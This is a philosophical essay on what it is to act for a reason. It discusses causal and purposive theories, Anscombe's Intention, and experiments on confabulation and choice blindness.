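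We also can't tell from guidance what Pete's reason is. He would steer his hand to the handle in the same way if he were returning the umbrella to a neighbour. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the recent versions of Frankfurt's view problematic even as accounts of what an action is, and recommends Anscombe's approach instead.

Arpaly and Schroeder's repair, in *In Praise of Desire*, is roughly that the attitudes must cause the action because they rationalise it. Fred Dretske's well-known example shows what "because" means here. When a soprano shatters a glass by singing an aria, the acoustic properties of her singing break it, and the meaning of the words makes no difference. Similarly, the climber's belief and desire loosen his hold because they are upsetting, not because they favour letting go. If an equally upsetting thought had favoured holding on tighter, his hands would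 have shaken just the same. Pete's belief that it will rain, by contrast, leads him to the umbrella because umbrellas keep off rain.

This is a good diagnosis, but someone could change the example. Suppose the climber is horrified precisely because letting go would make so much sense. The fact that his attitudes rationalise letting go is now part of what makes him tremble, yet when he lets go, he still isn't acting for a reason. Arpaly and Schroeder's condition also assumes that what a person believes or wants can affect what her body does. It surely can, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, nobody has a very good theory of how.

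Susanne Mantel, Errol Lord and John Hyman appeal to abilities or dispositions instead. For Mantel and Lord, someone who acts for a good reason manifests a competence in responding to reasons, or a kind of know-how. Mantel divides this competence into the abilities to recognise the relevant fact, to be suitably motivated by it and to carry out the action. Hyman thinks of desires as dispositions, which people manifest when they act to satisfy them.

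A disposition can cause something without being manifested in it. If a machine tests sugar lumps and grinds up the soluble ones, a lump's solubility causes it to fall apart, but the lump hasn't manifested its solubility because it hasn't dissolved. Likewise, the climber's desire to be rid of the weight causes his hands to loosen, but the loosening manifests his nervousness rather than that desire.

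One might object that "manifest" is just another name for "cause in the right way". A defender can answer that we need the distinction for sugar lumps anyway, so philosophers didn't invent it to save a theory of action. That seems fair, though it would help to know more about what the distinction is. Mantel's and Lord's accounts also need extending to bad reasons. If a dirty window makes a blue sky look grey, Pete may take the umbrella because he wrongly thinks it will rain. Perhaps he is exercising the same competence with poor information.

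### Changing Pete's morning

These accounts suggest that we can find out whether the clouds are Pete's reason by asking what he would do if things were different. We can compare him with a merely conditioned Pete, who has reached for the umbrella stand on so many grey mornings that the sight of a dark sky is now enough to make him do it. His reaching doesn't depend on where he is going or on what umbrellas are for. Both Petes take an umbrella on an ordinary cloudy morning, so we have to change the circumstances to tell them apart.

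| Change | Pete, if the clouds are his reason | Merely conditioned Pete |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is clear | Leaves the umbrella | Leaves the umbrella |
| The umbrella is in the kitchen, and he knows it | Fetches it from the kitchen | Reaches for the empty stand |
| He learns that he will be staying indoors | Leaves the umbrella | Takes it when he sees the sky |

We can't tell the two apart by clearing the sky, because the clouds make a difference to both. The other changes are more useful. They leave the clouds alone and change how Pete would have to stay dry, or whether he needs an umbrella to do so. Psychologists run a similar test on rats by making the food that a lever delivers worthless to the animals.

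The results are informative only if Pete knows about the change, and even then he might reach for the empty stand because he is distracted. One slip wouldn't show that he usually acts from mere conditioning. What he does next is better evidence. If he stops, looks puzzled and goes to the kitchen, his wish to stay dry is probably having some effect. He might also do well on one change and badly on another, so a habit may not fit neatly into one category.

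### Backup causes

The test can go wrong even if we know exactly what Pete would do. Suppose he has promised to lend a colleague his umbrella today but has forgotten the promise, and he takes the umbrella only because of the clouds. If the sky had been clear, he would have remembered the promise as he walked past the umbrella, and taken it for that reason. Since he would have taken it either way, the test wrongly implies that the clouds weren't his reason.

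Amelie is travelling to see Carol, not Steve, but if she had no reason to see Carol, she might well decide that Steve was worth the trip. Capraru overlooks this possibility. He says that if we took away her reason to see Carol and left everything else alone, she wouldn't travel, even to see Steve. That doesn't follow from the fact that she isn't actually travelling to see Steve.

We can sometimes deal with a backup reason by removing it as well. If the sky were clear and Pete knew that his colleague no longer needed the umbrella, he would not take it, which is the right result. But this works only if we know about the promise. Pete might also act on both considerations at once, each strong enough on its own. He would then take the umbrella whichever one we removed, even though both were his reasons.

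A backup can also make conditioning look like acting for a reason. Suppose that Pete's reach this morning was just conditioning, but that he is careful and would have caught himself if he had been staying in or if the stand had been empty. He would then behave exactly like the Pete in the middle column. Davidson and Frankfurt seem to disagree about this case. Pete's carefulness did nothing this morning, so for Davidson it can't have helped cause the reach. But Frankfurt's driver doesn't intervene either, and for Frankfurt his readiness to do so makes the coasting his own. Careful Pete does seem to be in control of his arm, but it doesn't follow that he reached for the umbrella because of the clouds. He would be just as ready to stop himself whatever had started the movement.

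Frankfurt's famous 1969 argument about responsibility also involves an unused ability to intervene. A man decides on his own to do something, not knowing that someone else was ready to make him do it if he had wavered. Frankfurt thinks the man is responsible, because the other person never interfered. Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's later view of action. If acting requires being able to change course, a man who couldn't have changed course seems not to have been acting. Frankfurt might reply that the man still guides his own movements as long as nobody interferes. But then Frankfurt has to explain why the driver's unused ability to intervene helps make the driver's behavior an action, while the other person's unused ability doesn't stop the man's behavior from being one. Perhaps the reason is that only the driver's ability belongs to the person who is acting.

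What Pete would have done in other circumstances is evidence about his reason, but it doesn't settle what his reason was. Causalists can explain this simply, since they think his reason depends on what actually caused him to take the umbrella.

### Purposes without causes

George Wilson and Scott Sehon think the reason for an action depends on its purpose, and that purposes are not a kind of cause. On their view, seeing Carol is Amelie's reason because she travels in order to see Carol. Carl Ginet appeals to an intention that accompanies the action, whether or not the intention causes it. If Amelie intends to see Carol by travelling to Chicago, she is travelling for that reason. Both proposals answer Davidson's question about people with two reasons, and neither requires Amelie to be thinking about Carol as she boards the plane.

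Their best argument combines this answer with the problem of deviant chains. Sehon points out that causalism owed much of its appeal to the apparent lack of an alternative, and now there is one. The alternative also explains the climber's case without having to specify the right way for attitudes to cause movements. His letting go wasn't aimed at anything, so he didn't do it for a reason. A critic of causalism can add that causalists themselves spot deviant chains this way. They see that the climber wasn't trying to get rid of the weight and then look for a fault in the causal chain, which suggests that purpose is the more basic idea.

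According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action, causalists usually answer that purposes are causes too. On this view, an action's having a goal means that the agent has that goal and that her having it causes the action in the right way. This may be true, but it again relies on the phrase "in the right way", which was the source of the problem.

Capraru has a better answer. He accepts that Wilson, Sehon and Ginet can say which reason Amelie acted on, but asks why people so regularly do what they have reason to do. Pete takes an umbrella when he is going out and it looks like rain, fetches it if it is in another room, and leaves it if he is staying at home. If wanting to stay dry has no effect on what he does, this pattern looks like an amazing run of luck. Wilson holds that it is simply a fundamental fact about agents that they don't even try to do things without some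 objective in view. Someone might add that we wouldn't say Pete was aiming to stay dry if his behaviour didn't fit that aim, but this only explains why we describe his behaviour as we do, not why his arm keeps moving in ways that fit the description.

Capraru distinguishes the claim that reasons cause actions from the claim that causing an action is what makes something the agent's reason for it. The regularity of Pete's behaviour is good evidence for the first claim. It less clearly supports the second, although Capraru thinks a version of his argument does. Wilson is willing to allow that reasons may cause actions, and mainly denies that this is what we mean when we explain an action by its reason. Abraham Roth suggests that one explanation can be both causal and purposive. When an organism does something because it needs water, getting water may be the goal of its behaviour, and the need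 for water may also have triggered it. Similarly, Pete may take the umbrella in order to stay dry, and his wish to stay dry may also cause him to take it.

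## Must the agent be able to say why it acted?

If someone asks Amelie why she is flying to Chicago, she will say that she is going to see Carol. For Davidson, her answer is evidence about what caused the trip, but seeing Carol could be her reason even if Amelie had no answer to give. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, instead defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies.

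Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses everyday examples to distinguish several senses of "Why?" If you tell me the cafeteria is serving french fries, I may ask why to find out how you know. If you tell me the lights went out, I may ask why and learn that a fuse blew. But if a man suddenly leaves a lecture and I ask why, I probably want his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee. Anscombe means this last sense. She can't define it as asking for a reason for acting, because that is what she wants to explain, so she looks at the answers people give.

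An agent can reject the question "Why are you doing that?" by saying he wasn't aware he was doing it. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints a passage in which a man is sawing a plank that happens to belong to Smith. Asked why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can say that he wasn't aware he was doing that. If he said the same about sawing a plank, we would wonder what he meant. So he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though there is only one act of sawing. The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the spasm people sometimes have as they fall asleep.

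In other answers, the agent accepts the question. The agent may mention something in the past that they see as good or bad ("he killed my father"), put the action in a certain light ("out of friendship"), or mention something they hope to bring about. But an agent who answers "for no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it" also accepts the question. Anscombe's view is therefore looser than the slogan that to act intentionally is to act for a reason. Alvarez's doodler acts intentionally on Anscombe's definition, as long as she knows that she is doodling.

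### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source and told him so. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war, and the poisoner thinks better men will govern if the chiefs die. While the man pumps, his muscles contract, his arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a noticeable rhythm.

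There are many true descriptions of what he is doing, and we can sort them by asking him why. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, and, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* continues the exchange, he is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. If he has joined the plot, his answers give a series:

- A: He is moving his arm up and down.
- B: He is operating the pump.
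- C: He is replenishing the water supply.
- D: He is poisoning the inhabitants.

Each description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. Anscombe thinks that these are four descriptions of one action. He doesn't have to stop pumping to do the poisoning. If we ask why he is clicking out that rhythm, he says he hadn't noticed, so the clicking isn't part of the series. If we ask why he is poisoning the inhabitants, he may say that he wants good men in power, but that is a result he hopes for later, not another description of what he is doing at the pump.

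Another man might know about the poison and say that he doesn't care about it and is only doing his job. If that is true, he isn't poisoning anyone intentionally, though he may well be to blame for their deaths. But if he normally goes home at six, and tonight he keeps pumping until the poisoned water reaches the tank, we have good reason to doubt him. So Anscombe can explain intention through the agent's answers without believing every answer.

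### Nothing extra in the action

Anscombe denies that calling an action intentional mentions some "extra feature" that exists when the agent performs it. If she is right, neither a silent rehearsal nor anything else going on alongside the pumping makes it intentional. Her argument is very compressed. Speaks reconstructs it roughly as follows.

1. Suppose the man's movement is intentional because of some feature he has at the time.
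2. Actions are intentional under descriptions, so this feature must make it the case that he is intentionally replenishing the water supply and not, say, intentionally making a clicking noise.
3. But a feature of the man considered by himself is connected with these descriptions only by accident.
4. So that feature can't be what makes his action intentional.

This argument works well if the feature is something like muscular tension or a feeling of effort, since someone could have the same feeling while doing something different. As Speaks points out, it works less well if the feature is an intention. The connection between an intention to greet someone and waving hello isn't accidental, because the intention is about greeting. The beliefs and desires in Davidson's theory are also about what the agent is doing, so the argument doesn't refute him.

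Words that run through the agent's head can also be about the action, but Anscombe has a separate argument against relying on them. Someone can say "I hereby intend to be honest" to himself as a joke, without intending to be honest.

### The order that a syllogism describes

In the second half of the book, Anscombe turns to Aristotle's practical syllogism, an argument whose conclusion is an action. Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, discusses her example of a farmer who reasons that the Hereford market has good Jersey cows, and so goes there. Strictly speaking, the conclusion is his going, and "so I'll go there" only puts it into words.

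The farmer wants a Jersey cow, but Anscombe doesn't count this as one of his premises. What he wants determines what he does with the premise about Hereford. If he wanted to run the farm into the ground, the same fact might be a reason to stay away. A want can sometimes be a premise. In a case that Anscombe credits to Anselm Müller, someone wants to kill her parents and therefore consults a psychiatrist. She takes her desire to kill them into account as a fact, but she acts on her desire to get rid of the trouble.

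Hardly anybody goes through such arguments before acting, and Anscombe says it would be absurd to set them out in full if they were meant to describe what goes on in people's minds. She thinks they describe an order "which is there whenever actions are done with intentions" (quoted in McGinn, *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*). She found the same order by questioning the man at the pump. His answers led from the movement of his arm to what he was after, and a syllogism runs the other way, from something wanted to something he can do here and now. Frey (2023) describes the syllogism as representing the action as a valid argument whose premises show what is good about doing it.

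So we can write out a syllogism for Pete even if his attention is on his phone call: it is going to rain, an umbrella will keep the rain off, so he takes the umbrella. The syllogism can be true of his action, much as a grammatical analysis is true of a sentence whose speaker has never heard of a subordinate clause.

In the 1970s Anscombe came to think that reasoning is practical mainly because of how people use its premises. Pete could also use the fact that it is going to rain to conclude that the pavement will be wet. Her later view still doesn't require him to rehearse his reasoning, since he can put a fact to practical use without reciting it.

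More than one order may fit what an agent does. Amelie's trip fits both "Carol is in Chicago, so I'll go there" and "Steve is in Chicago, so I'll go there". This is Davidson's challenge again. Grammatical analysis has the same problem with ambiguous sentences, which we usually resolve by asking the speaker. Anscombe can likewise appeal to what Amelie would say, and to what she does when she gets to Chicago. But then it matters a good deal whether people are right about why they do things.

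### The shopping list and the carbon copies

It also matters whether agents are right about what they are doing. Pete does not need to look at his hand to say that he is taking an umbrella. Anscombe calls this "practical knowledge" and introduces it by imagining a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys.

The man's shopping list and the detective's record of what he buys may contain the same words, but a mismatch with what he bought is a different mistake in each case. If the man has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and changing the word on the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Anscombe thinks that an agent's knowledge of her own action is like the shopping list. The agent doesn't find out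 what she is doing by watching herself, the way the detective watches the man.

Still, a shopping list isn't knowledge, and someone who puts margarine in his basket thinking it is butter doesn't know that he is buying butter. Anscombe raises this problem with a man who directs a project, such as the construction of a building, without seeing it. His orders may not be carried out, so one response is that he knows only what he intends. Ozaltun, in a commentary on this passage, argues that Anscombe doesn't accept this response, and that practical knowledge is knowledge of what actually happens. If so, the director can know that the house is going up when the builders are following his orders, but not when they have all gone home.

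Davidson gives the standard counterexample. A man is writing on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon paper, and he presses hard because he wants ten copies. He isn't sure that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If it is, he seems to be making ten copies intentionally without knowing that he is making them.

A man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies, and succeeds, makes them intentionally. Pressing hard is a sensible way to make carbon copies, and he succeeds because he does it. If his success were like winning a lottery, it would be right to say that he was only trying to make ten copies and happened to succeed.

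A better reply is that someone can be doing something even when it isn't going well. A woman can know that she is baking a cake even though it may sink. If the man would check the bottom sheet and start again on finding it blank, then perhaps he knows that he is making ten copies but doesn't yet know whether this attempt will be enough. However, this reply doesn't help if he has only one stack of paper and no time for a second try.

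Kieran Setiya weakens the requirement instead. According to Speaks, Setiya proposes that anyone who does something intentionally must be doing *something* in the belief that she is doing it. The copier meets this requirement because he correctly believes that he is writing and pressing hard. Speaks thinks this version is true but notes that it can't achieve what Anscombe wanted from her account. For example, it doesn't imply that someone who turns on a light and alerts a burglar does only the first intentionally.

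Pete easily meets Setiya's requirement while he is thinking about his phone call, but it only concerns what he is doing, and he might meet it without having any idea why he is doing it. Speaks reads Anscombe's attempt to separate voluntary from involuntary movements as also requiring the agent to know, without observation, what led her to act. He objects that people deceive themselves. A man may intentionally phone his former wife while sincerely but wrongly believing that he only wants to return a book. Speaks sees no way around this objection. Some psychologists think that people are wrong about why they act even when they have nothing to hide from themselves, which would make it harder to dismiss such cases as rare breakdowns.

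### Fake heartbeats and identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their choices and judgements by relying on everyday theories about what usually causes what, rather than by looking into their own minds. When the theory happens to be right, so is the explanation. If Pete says he took the umbrella because of the clouds, he may be right for the same reason his neighbour would be, which is that people generally take umbrellas because of clouds.

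When someone's explanation of her action seems wrong, there are three possibilities. She may have had no reason for it. She may have had a different reason from the one she gave. Or she may have had roughly the reason she gave but described it badly, by exaggerating it or leaving something out.

Some of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence doesn't bear on any of these. They describe a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray, in which people afraid of snakes watched slides of them while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The sound was fake and didn't speed up when a snake appeared. These people later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had been told the sounds were just noise. But when the experimenters asked how much they feared snakes, their answers showed no drop in fear. This suggests they were unaware of a change in themselves. However, they presumably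 approached the snake because the experimenters had asked them to, and nothing in the result suggests they would have been wrong about that reason.

The study of stockings looks more damaging. Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. Wilson and Nisbett reported in 1978 that 12% chose the pair on the far left, 17% the next, 31% the next, and 40% the pair on the far right. When asked why, people mentioned features such as the "knit, sheerness, and weave", according to *Confabulation and rational obligations for self knowledge*. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had any effect.

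This has become the textbook example of confabulation, which is sincerely giving a reason that played no part in producing the action. But the figures show less than people often assume. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen each pair. Only about one shopper in five would have had to choose differently to produce the actual result. Position may have influenced more people than that, but we can't say that any particular shopper chose her pair because of its position. The pairs didn't really differ in knit or sheerness, so nobody chose a pair because it was in fact better.

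Presumably nobody thought that a pair must be good because it was on the right, so position was a merely explanatory reason even for the shoppers it influenced. The study therefore doesn't show that the shoppers acted on a different consideration from the one they reported.

They may still have chosen for a reason even though the stockings were identical, because people can act on false beliefs, as Othello did when he acted on an infidelity that never happened. The percentages are consistent with two explanations. A woman may have felt each pair in turn and chosen the last because it seemed slightly softer. She would then be right about her motivating reason, though wrong about the stockings, and the pair's position may explain why it seemed softer. Alternatively, she may have just pointed at a pair and thought of its softness only when the interviewer asked her to explain. In that case she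 had no reason for choosing that pair over the others, although she still had a reason to choose one, because the interviewer had asked her to.

Sandis argues in *Verbal Reports and "Real" Reasons* that people often correctly report the considerations they acted on while having little idea why they took those considerations to be reasons. A shopper could know that she chose the stockings because they seemed soft without knowing what made them seem soft. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that philosophers and psychologists who have used the study confuse introspecting a decision with knowing what caused it. Someone who can't report the cause of a decision may still have noticed the decision.

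In a 2014 critical review, Ben Newell and David Shanks doubt that many studies of unconscious influence have measured awareness properly. Experimenters need to ask about whatever guided the choice before people forget it. In the stocking study, position may not have guided the choice. If shoppers look at the pairs from left to right and prefer a new pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far, many will choose one on the right. They would be comparing quality, as they said they were, and could truthfully deny caring about position.

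On this account, the shoppers had roughly the reason they gave but reported it badly. A fully accurate report would have been "it seemed as good as the others, and I looked at it last". Saying that the knit was better exaggerated this reason, but it wasn't pure invention. But we don't know that the shoppers used this rule. The study shows that people can be unaware of something that affects their choices, not which of the three possibilities explains what the shoppers said.

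### Swapped photographs

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment in which they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on only 13% of these trials. Even counting those who later said they had suspected something, detection was not much above a quarter. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

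Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned details that only the wrong photograph had, such as earrings. Unlike the shopper's remark about softness, such an explanation can't be the person's real reason, even badly described, because the face she picked had no earrings.

They don't show whether she had another reason or none. She may have picked the first face for its hair and forgotten by the time the experimenter asked, or she may simply have liked it. The question also misled her, since "Why did you choose this one?" implies that she did choose it. She may have answered by looking for something to like in the photograph in front of her. If she said only that the woman had a nice face, that might also have been true of the woman she originally chose.

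The researchers also compared what people said about swapped photographs with what they said about photographs they had really chosen. The two sets of explanations were about equally detailed, emotional and confident. This is a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds convincing. But true and invented explanations can sound alike, so the similarity isn't a good reason to think that the ordinary explanations were also invented.

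The effect isn't limited to faces. Imperfect Cognitions' *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015) describes low rates of detection across several senses and settings. In 2010, for example, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 supermarket customers to taste jams or smell teas, then secretly swapped the samples. The customers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. The same group of researchers produced the original finding, so this study extends it but doesn't independently check it.

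Anscombe's view survives choice blindness because it concerns what an agent knows while she is acting. Choice blindness seems a harder case for her than the stockings, since a participant who is asked which face she chose will point to the wrong one, and so seems to be wrong about what she did as well as why. But when she first pointed, she presumably knew which face she was pointing at. She lost track of it a few seconds later, with the help of a conjuring trick. Setiya's requirement survives for the same reason. The evidence does refute the claim that an agent can always give her reason correctly afterwards, but neither Anscombe nor Setiya needs that claim.

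An invented explanation can also affect later choices. The Brains Blog's *Authoring choices and constructing the self* suggests that when people don't know the source of a choice, they can become its author by giving a reason for it, even if that reason didn't originally cause it. The explanation can't change the past, but someone who has just told an experimenter that she likes earrings may look for earrings next time, and then they could really be her reason.

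### Borg's defence

Some philosophers draw a more radical conclusion from experiments like these. John Doris argues that someone isn't exercising agency if the causes of her behaviour wouldn't strike her as reasons for it if she knew about them. He adds that we aren't justified in saying she is exercising agency unless we can confidently rule out such causes. The position of a pair of stockings is such a cause. If Doris is right, the shopper's sensible answer doesn't show that she was exercising agency.

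*Acting for Reasons* (Borg, 2024) defends the common-sense view that people generally do things because of what they want and believe. It doesn't claim that they always do, or that they always reason well. Much of the evidence against this view is that people give wrong answers to puzzles. *In Defence of Individual Rationality* (Borg, 2022) argues that they often do so because they understand the question differently from the experimenter.

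One of her examples is Linda, whom an experimenter describes as a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Borg suggests that they reasonably assume the experimenter wouldn't have mentioned Linda's politics unless they mattered. Her explanation of another puzzle is less convincing. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Borg thinks they take "$1 more" to mean what they would have to pay for the bat after buying the ball. But people tend to accept that they were wrong once they see the answer worked out, which would be odd if they had merely understood the question differently.

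Her argument doesn't depend on the bat and ball problem. Someone who gets a sum wrong may still be acting for a reason, just as Pete is if a dirty window makes him think that it will rain. The harder cases are those in which the agent seems to have consulted no reason. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025), Borg distinguishes two kinds of mental shortcut. Someone who relies on a habit they follow regardless of the evidence isn't responding to reasons. But someone who relies on a rule of thumb based on only some of the evidence may be responding to reasons quite sensibly, given how little the decision matters.

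Preferring a later pair of stockings when it seems at least as good as the others would be a rule of the second kind. Shoppers who followed it would choose pairs further to the right when all the pairs seemed equally good, but they would still respond to differences in quality. We could test this as we tested Pete, by changing the situation instead of asking for an explanation. If the pair on the far right had a hole in it, a shopper who was comparing quality would leave it on the table, while one who was merely drawn to the right would still take it.

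## Must the agent see the consideration as a reason?

A shopper who leaves the torn stockings on the table is responding to the hole in them. Many philosophers think that to act for a reason, she must also see the hole as a reason to leave them, because they can imagine people who respond to their circumstances in all the right ways and still seem to act for no reason.

Warren Quinn described such a person in 1993. Whenever this man sees a radio that is off, he is disposed to turn it on. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his movements aren't reflexes. He will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that they are wired to explosives. So he would pass the tests that distinguish Pete from someone merely conditioned to reach for an umbrella stand.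 He has something that works like a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and together they cause him to turn on the radio, even though he sees nothing that counts in favor of doing so.

Quinn concluded that this state gives the man no normative reason. He might still have a motivating reason, since Othello had a motivating reason without a normative one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons notes, someone who turns on a radio from a brute disposition doesn't seem to be acting for a reason. A natural explanation is that people act for reasons only when they take some consideration to favour what they do, a view philosophers call the guise of reasons. Even Davidson wrote in 1963 that, from the agent's point of view, there is something to be said for the action, though this is hard to reconcile with his own example of a man with a yen to drink paint.

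Smithies and Weiss instead deny that the radio man has a desire. They think that desiring something involves being disposed to feel attracted to it, or averse to going without it, and he has no such feelings. They are writing about normative reasons, but a causal theorist could likewise say that the radio man lacks the desire that Davidson's theory requires. Pete, by contrast, is disposed to feel averse to getting soaked, even if he feels no aversion while he thinks about his phone call. So the radio man does lack something, but it may not be the thought that he has a reason.

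### Korsgaard's guidance condition

Korsgaard holds the most demanding version, on which the agent must be moved by recognising the consideration as a reason. She supports it with Thomas Nagel's example of a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. Someone could equally be conditioned to put the coin in a drinks machine. He would be doing the correct thing, but she thinks this wouldn't make him any more rational than the first man. To act rationally, on her view, he must also grasp how the coin is connected with the drink, and act because he grasps it.

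Railton worried that someone could also be conditioned to recognise reasons. Korsgaard's later work offers a reply, based on what she calls constitutive principles. A house that lets in the rain is defective by a standard that applies to it simply because it is a house. Similarly, she thinks anyone who acts is subject to the principle of taking the means to their ends. If this principle guides the man when he recognises the coin as a means to a drink, he does not have to recognise any further reason. He can also follow the principle badly, just as someone thrashing about in a pool can count as swimming badly because he is trying to swim.

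This reply leads to a dilemma. If following the principle requires recognising that one's action accords with it, and being moved by that, the regress starts again. Korsgaard seems to deny that it requires this, since she says that following a principle is embodied in recognising certain considerations as reasons. But then people can be active, and not merely conditioned, without a further act of recognition. If they can follow a principle in this way, why can't Pete respond to the clouds in the same way? Korsgaard could insist that principles differ from reasons. But she was worried that people might do what a reason favours by accident, and they might also conform to a principle by accident.

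Korsgaard's condition is attractive partly because we want people to be answerable for what they do, but a weaker condition may be enough for that. Suppose a man keeps putting off ringing his brother and tells himself that he is too busy. His wife points out that he is putting it off because his brother never repaid a loan. He sees that she is right, decides that this is a silly reason, and rings him. It was fair to ask him to answer for the delay, even though he hadn't recognised his reason. If he agreed with her and still couldn't bring himself to ring, the loan would still explain the delay, but there would be less point in arguing with him. So answerability may require that people can stand by their reasons or stop acting on them once they learn what they are, but not that they recognised them when they acted.

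### Believing that something is a reason

A less demanding view is that the agent must believe that the consideration is a reason. Alex Gregory defended a view of this kind in 2021. The view's implications for Pete depend on what kind of belief it requires.

Schlosser considers three ways an agent might see a consideration as a reason. Requiring an occurrent belief would be too demanding, because people rarely think about which considerations favour which actions, even when deliberating. T. M. Scanlon requires a belief that the person has reflected on and accepted. This also seems too strong, since someone in an unfamiliar situation may find it obvious what to do, and children take many things as reasons without having reflected on them. The remaining option is a disposition to agree that the consideration is a reason, which Pete surely has.

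Schlosser rejects this option too, using the example of George, who picked up racist attitudes as a child. George is disposed to assent to racist claims, including claims about what would be a reason for what, but he doesn't endorse them on reflection and never acts in light of them. Schlosser concludes that George believes the racist considerations are reasons but doesn't take them as reasons. This shows at most that believing something to be a reason isn't enough for taking it as one. Defenders of the belief requirement only need to claim that such a belief is necessary for acting for a reason, and George isn't a counterexample to that.

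People who act in anger are a bigger problem for this requirement. Someone who kicks a jammed printer may agree, even while kicking it, that nothing counts in favor of doing so. We could say that he kicks it for no reason, like Alvarez's plate-smasher. Or we could weaken the requirement again, so that the consideration only has to *seem* to be a reason. The jam might seem to him to be a reason to kick the printer even though he knows it isn't, just as one line in a familiar optical illusion still looks longer than the other after we have measured them and found them equal.

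But it is unclear what this seeming is. Schlosser doubts that anyone could be aware of one thing as supporting another without having the concept of support. If he is right, the seeming requires the same concept as the belief. If instead the seeming is just a matter of what draws Pete's attention, it isn't enough, because racist considerations come to George's mind while he decides what to do, and he dismisses them.

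### Schlosser's account of reason-taking

Schlosser's own proposal is that someone who is considering what to do takes a consideration as a reason for an action if and only if:

1. She takes the consideration to be the case.
2. Taking it to be the case disposes her to perform the action.
3. She is aware that it disposes her to perform the action.
4. She is disposed to give the consideration as a reason for the action in discussions of what justifies it.
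5. This disposition to give it as a reason causes her, in a non-deviant way, to be disposed to act as she does.

It seems to Sue, on the river bank, that the child will drown, and this moves her towards jumping in. She may be aware of this only in the sense that her attention goes to the jump. If someone asked her to justify jumping in, she would mention the child. She does not have to think about reasons at any point, and she need never have reflected on whether a drowning child is a reason to jump into a river. Schlosser thinks people mostly learn what to give and accept as reasons from their upbringing and from imitating others.

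Schlosser requires less for fully habitual actions. Pete may have started locking his front door because his parents told him to, and he may never have thought about burglars when deciding whether to lock it. According to Schlosser, Pete still locks it for a reason if he is disposed to justify locking it by mentioning burglars, this disposition causes or sustains his intention to lock it, and the intention guides his action. On this view, taking something as a reason can consist in a disposition alone.

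The causal requirement makes this account better than believing whatever people say about their reasons. A woman who pointed at a pair of stockings and only then thought of their softness may well have been disposed to justify her choice by citing it. But this disposition didn't cause her to point, so softness wasn't her reason.

Still, it seems backwards to say that Pete takes the umbrella because he is disposed to cite the clouds. Surely he would cite the clouds because they move him to take it. Schlosser answers that the disposition can be what Dretske calls a structuring cause, which explains why one thing leads to another, as the wiring in a house explains why pressing a switch turns on the light. This makes sense, but the better candidate for the structuring cause is whatever explains both Pete's taking the umbrella and his citing the clouds, such as his having learned what umbrellas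 are for. Someone could have learned that without being able to justify anything.

Schlosser accepts that three-year-olds act for reasons in a weaker sense. Their mental states explain what they do and make it rational, and they can choose good means to their ends. But they can't yet take themselves to be justified. He doesn't mind if people use the phrase "acting for reasons" more broadly than he does, as long as they accept that this difference is real.

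### The taking condition on inference

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about inference. Suppose you remember that it rained last night, and you know that if it rained the streets are wet, so you conclude that the streets are wet. Now suppose a depressed person starts thinking about the suffering in the world whenever he thinks that he is having fun. In both cases one thought causes another, but only you are making an inference. Boghossian (2014) explains the difference by holding that people who infer take their premises to support their conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. He calls this the taking condition.

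If taking is believing, and you have to reason from that belief as you do from your premises, the Tortoise's regress returns. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, mentions a possible way out: the belief could be a background condition that enables you to draw the conclusion without being one of your premises. But then we need to know how it does this. If the belief only has to cause the conclusion, we face the climber's problem again, because the depressive might satisfy the condition by accident. He might believe that his enjoyment proves that others are suffering, and find this belief so upsetting that he starts thinking about suffering.

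The best argument for the taking condition is that people can't sensibly draw an inference that they judge to be bad. *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough* contrasts this with the gambler's fallacy. A gambler who thinks that red is due after a run of black is being irrational. But if someone says "It rained, so the streets are wet, though that's a bad inference", it is hard to make sense of her. The taking condition explains why, since she is inferring only if she takes the rain to support her conclusion, and she says that it doesn't.

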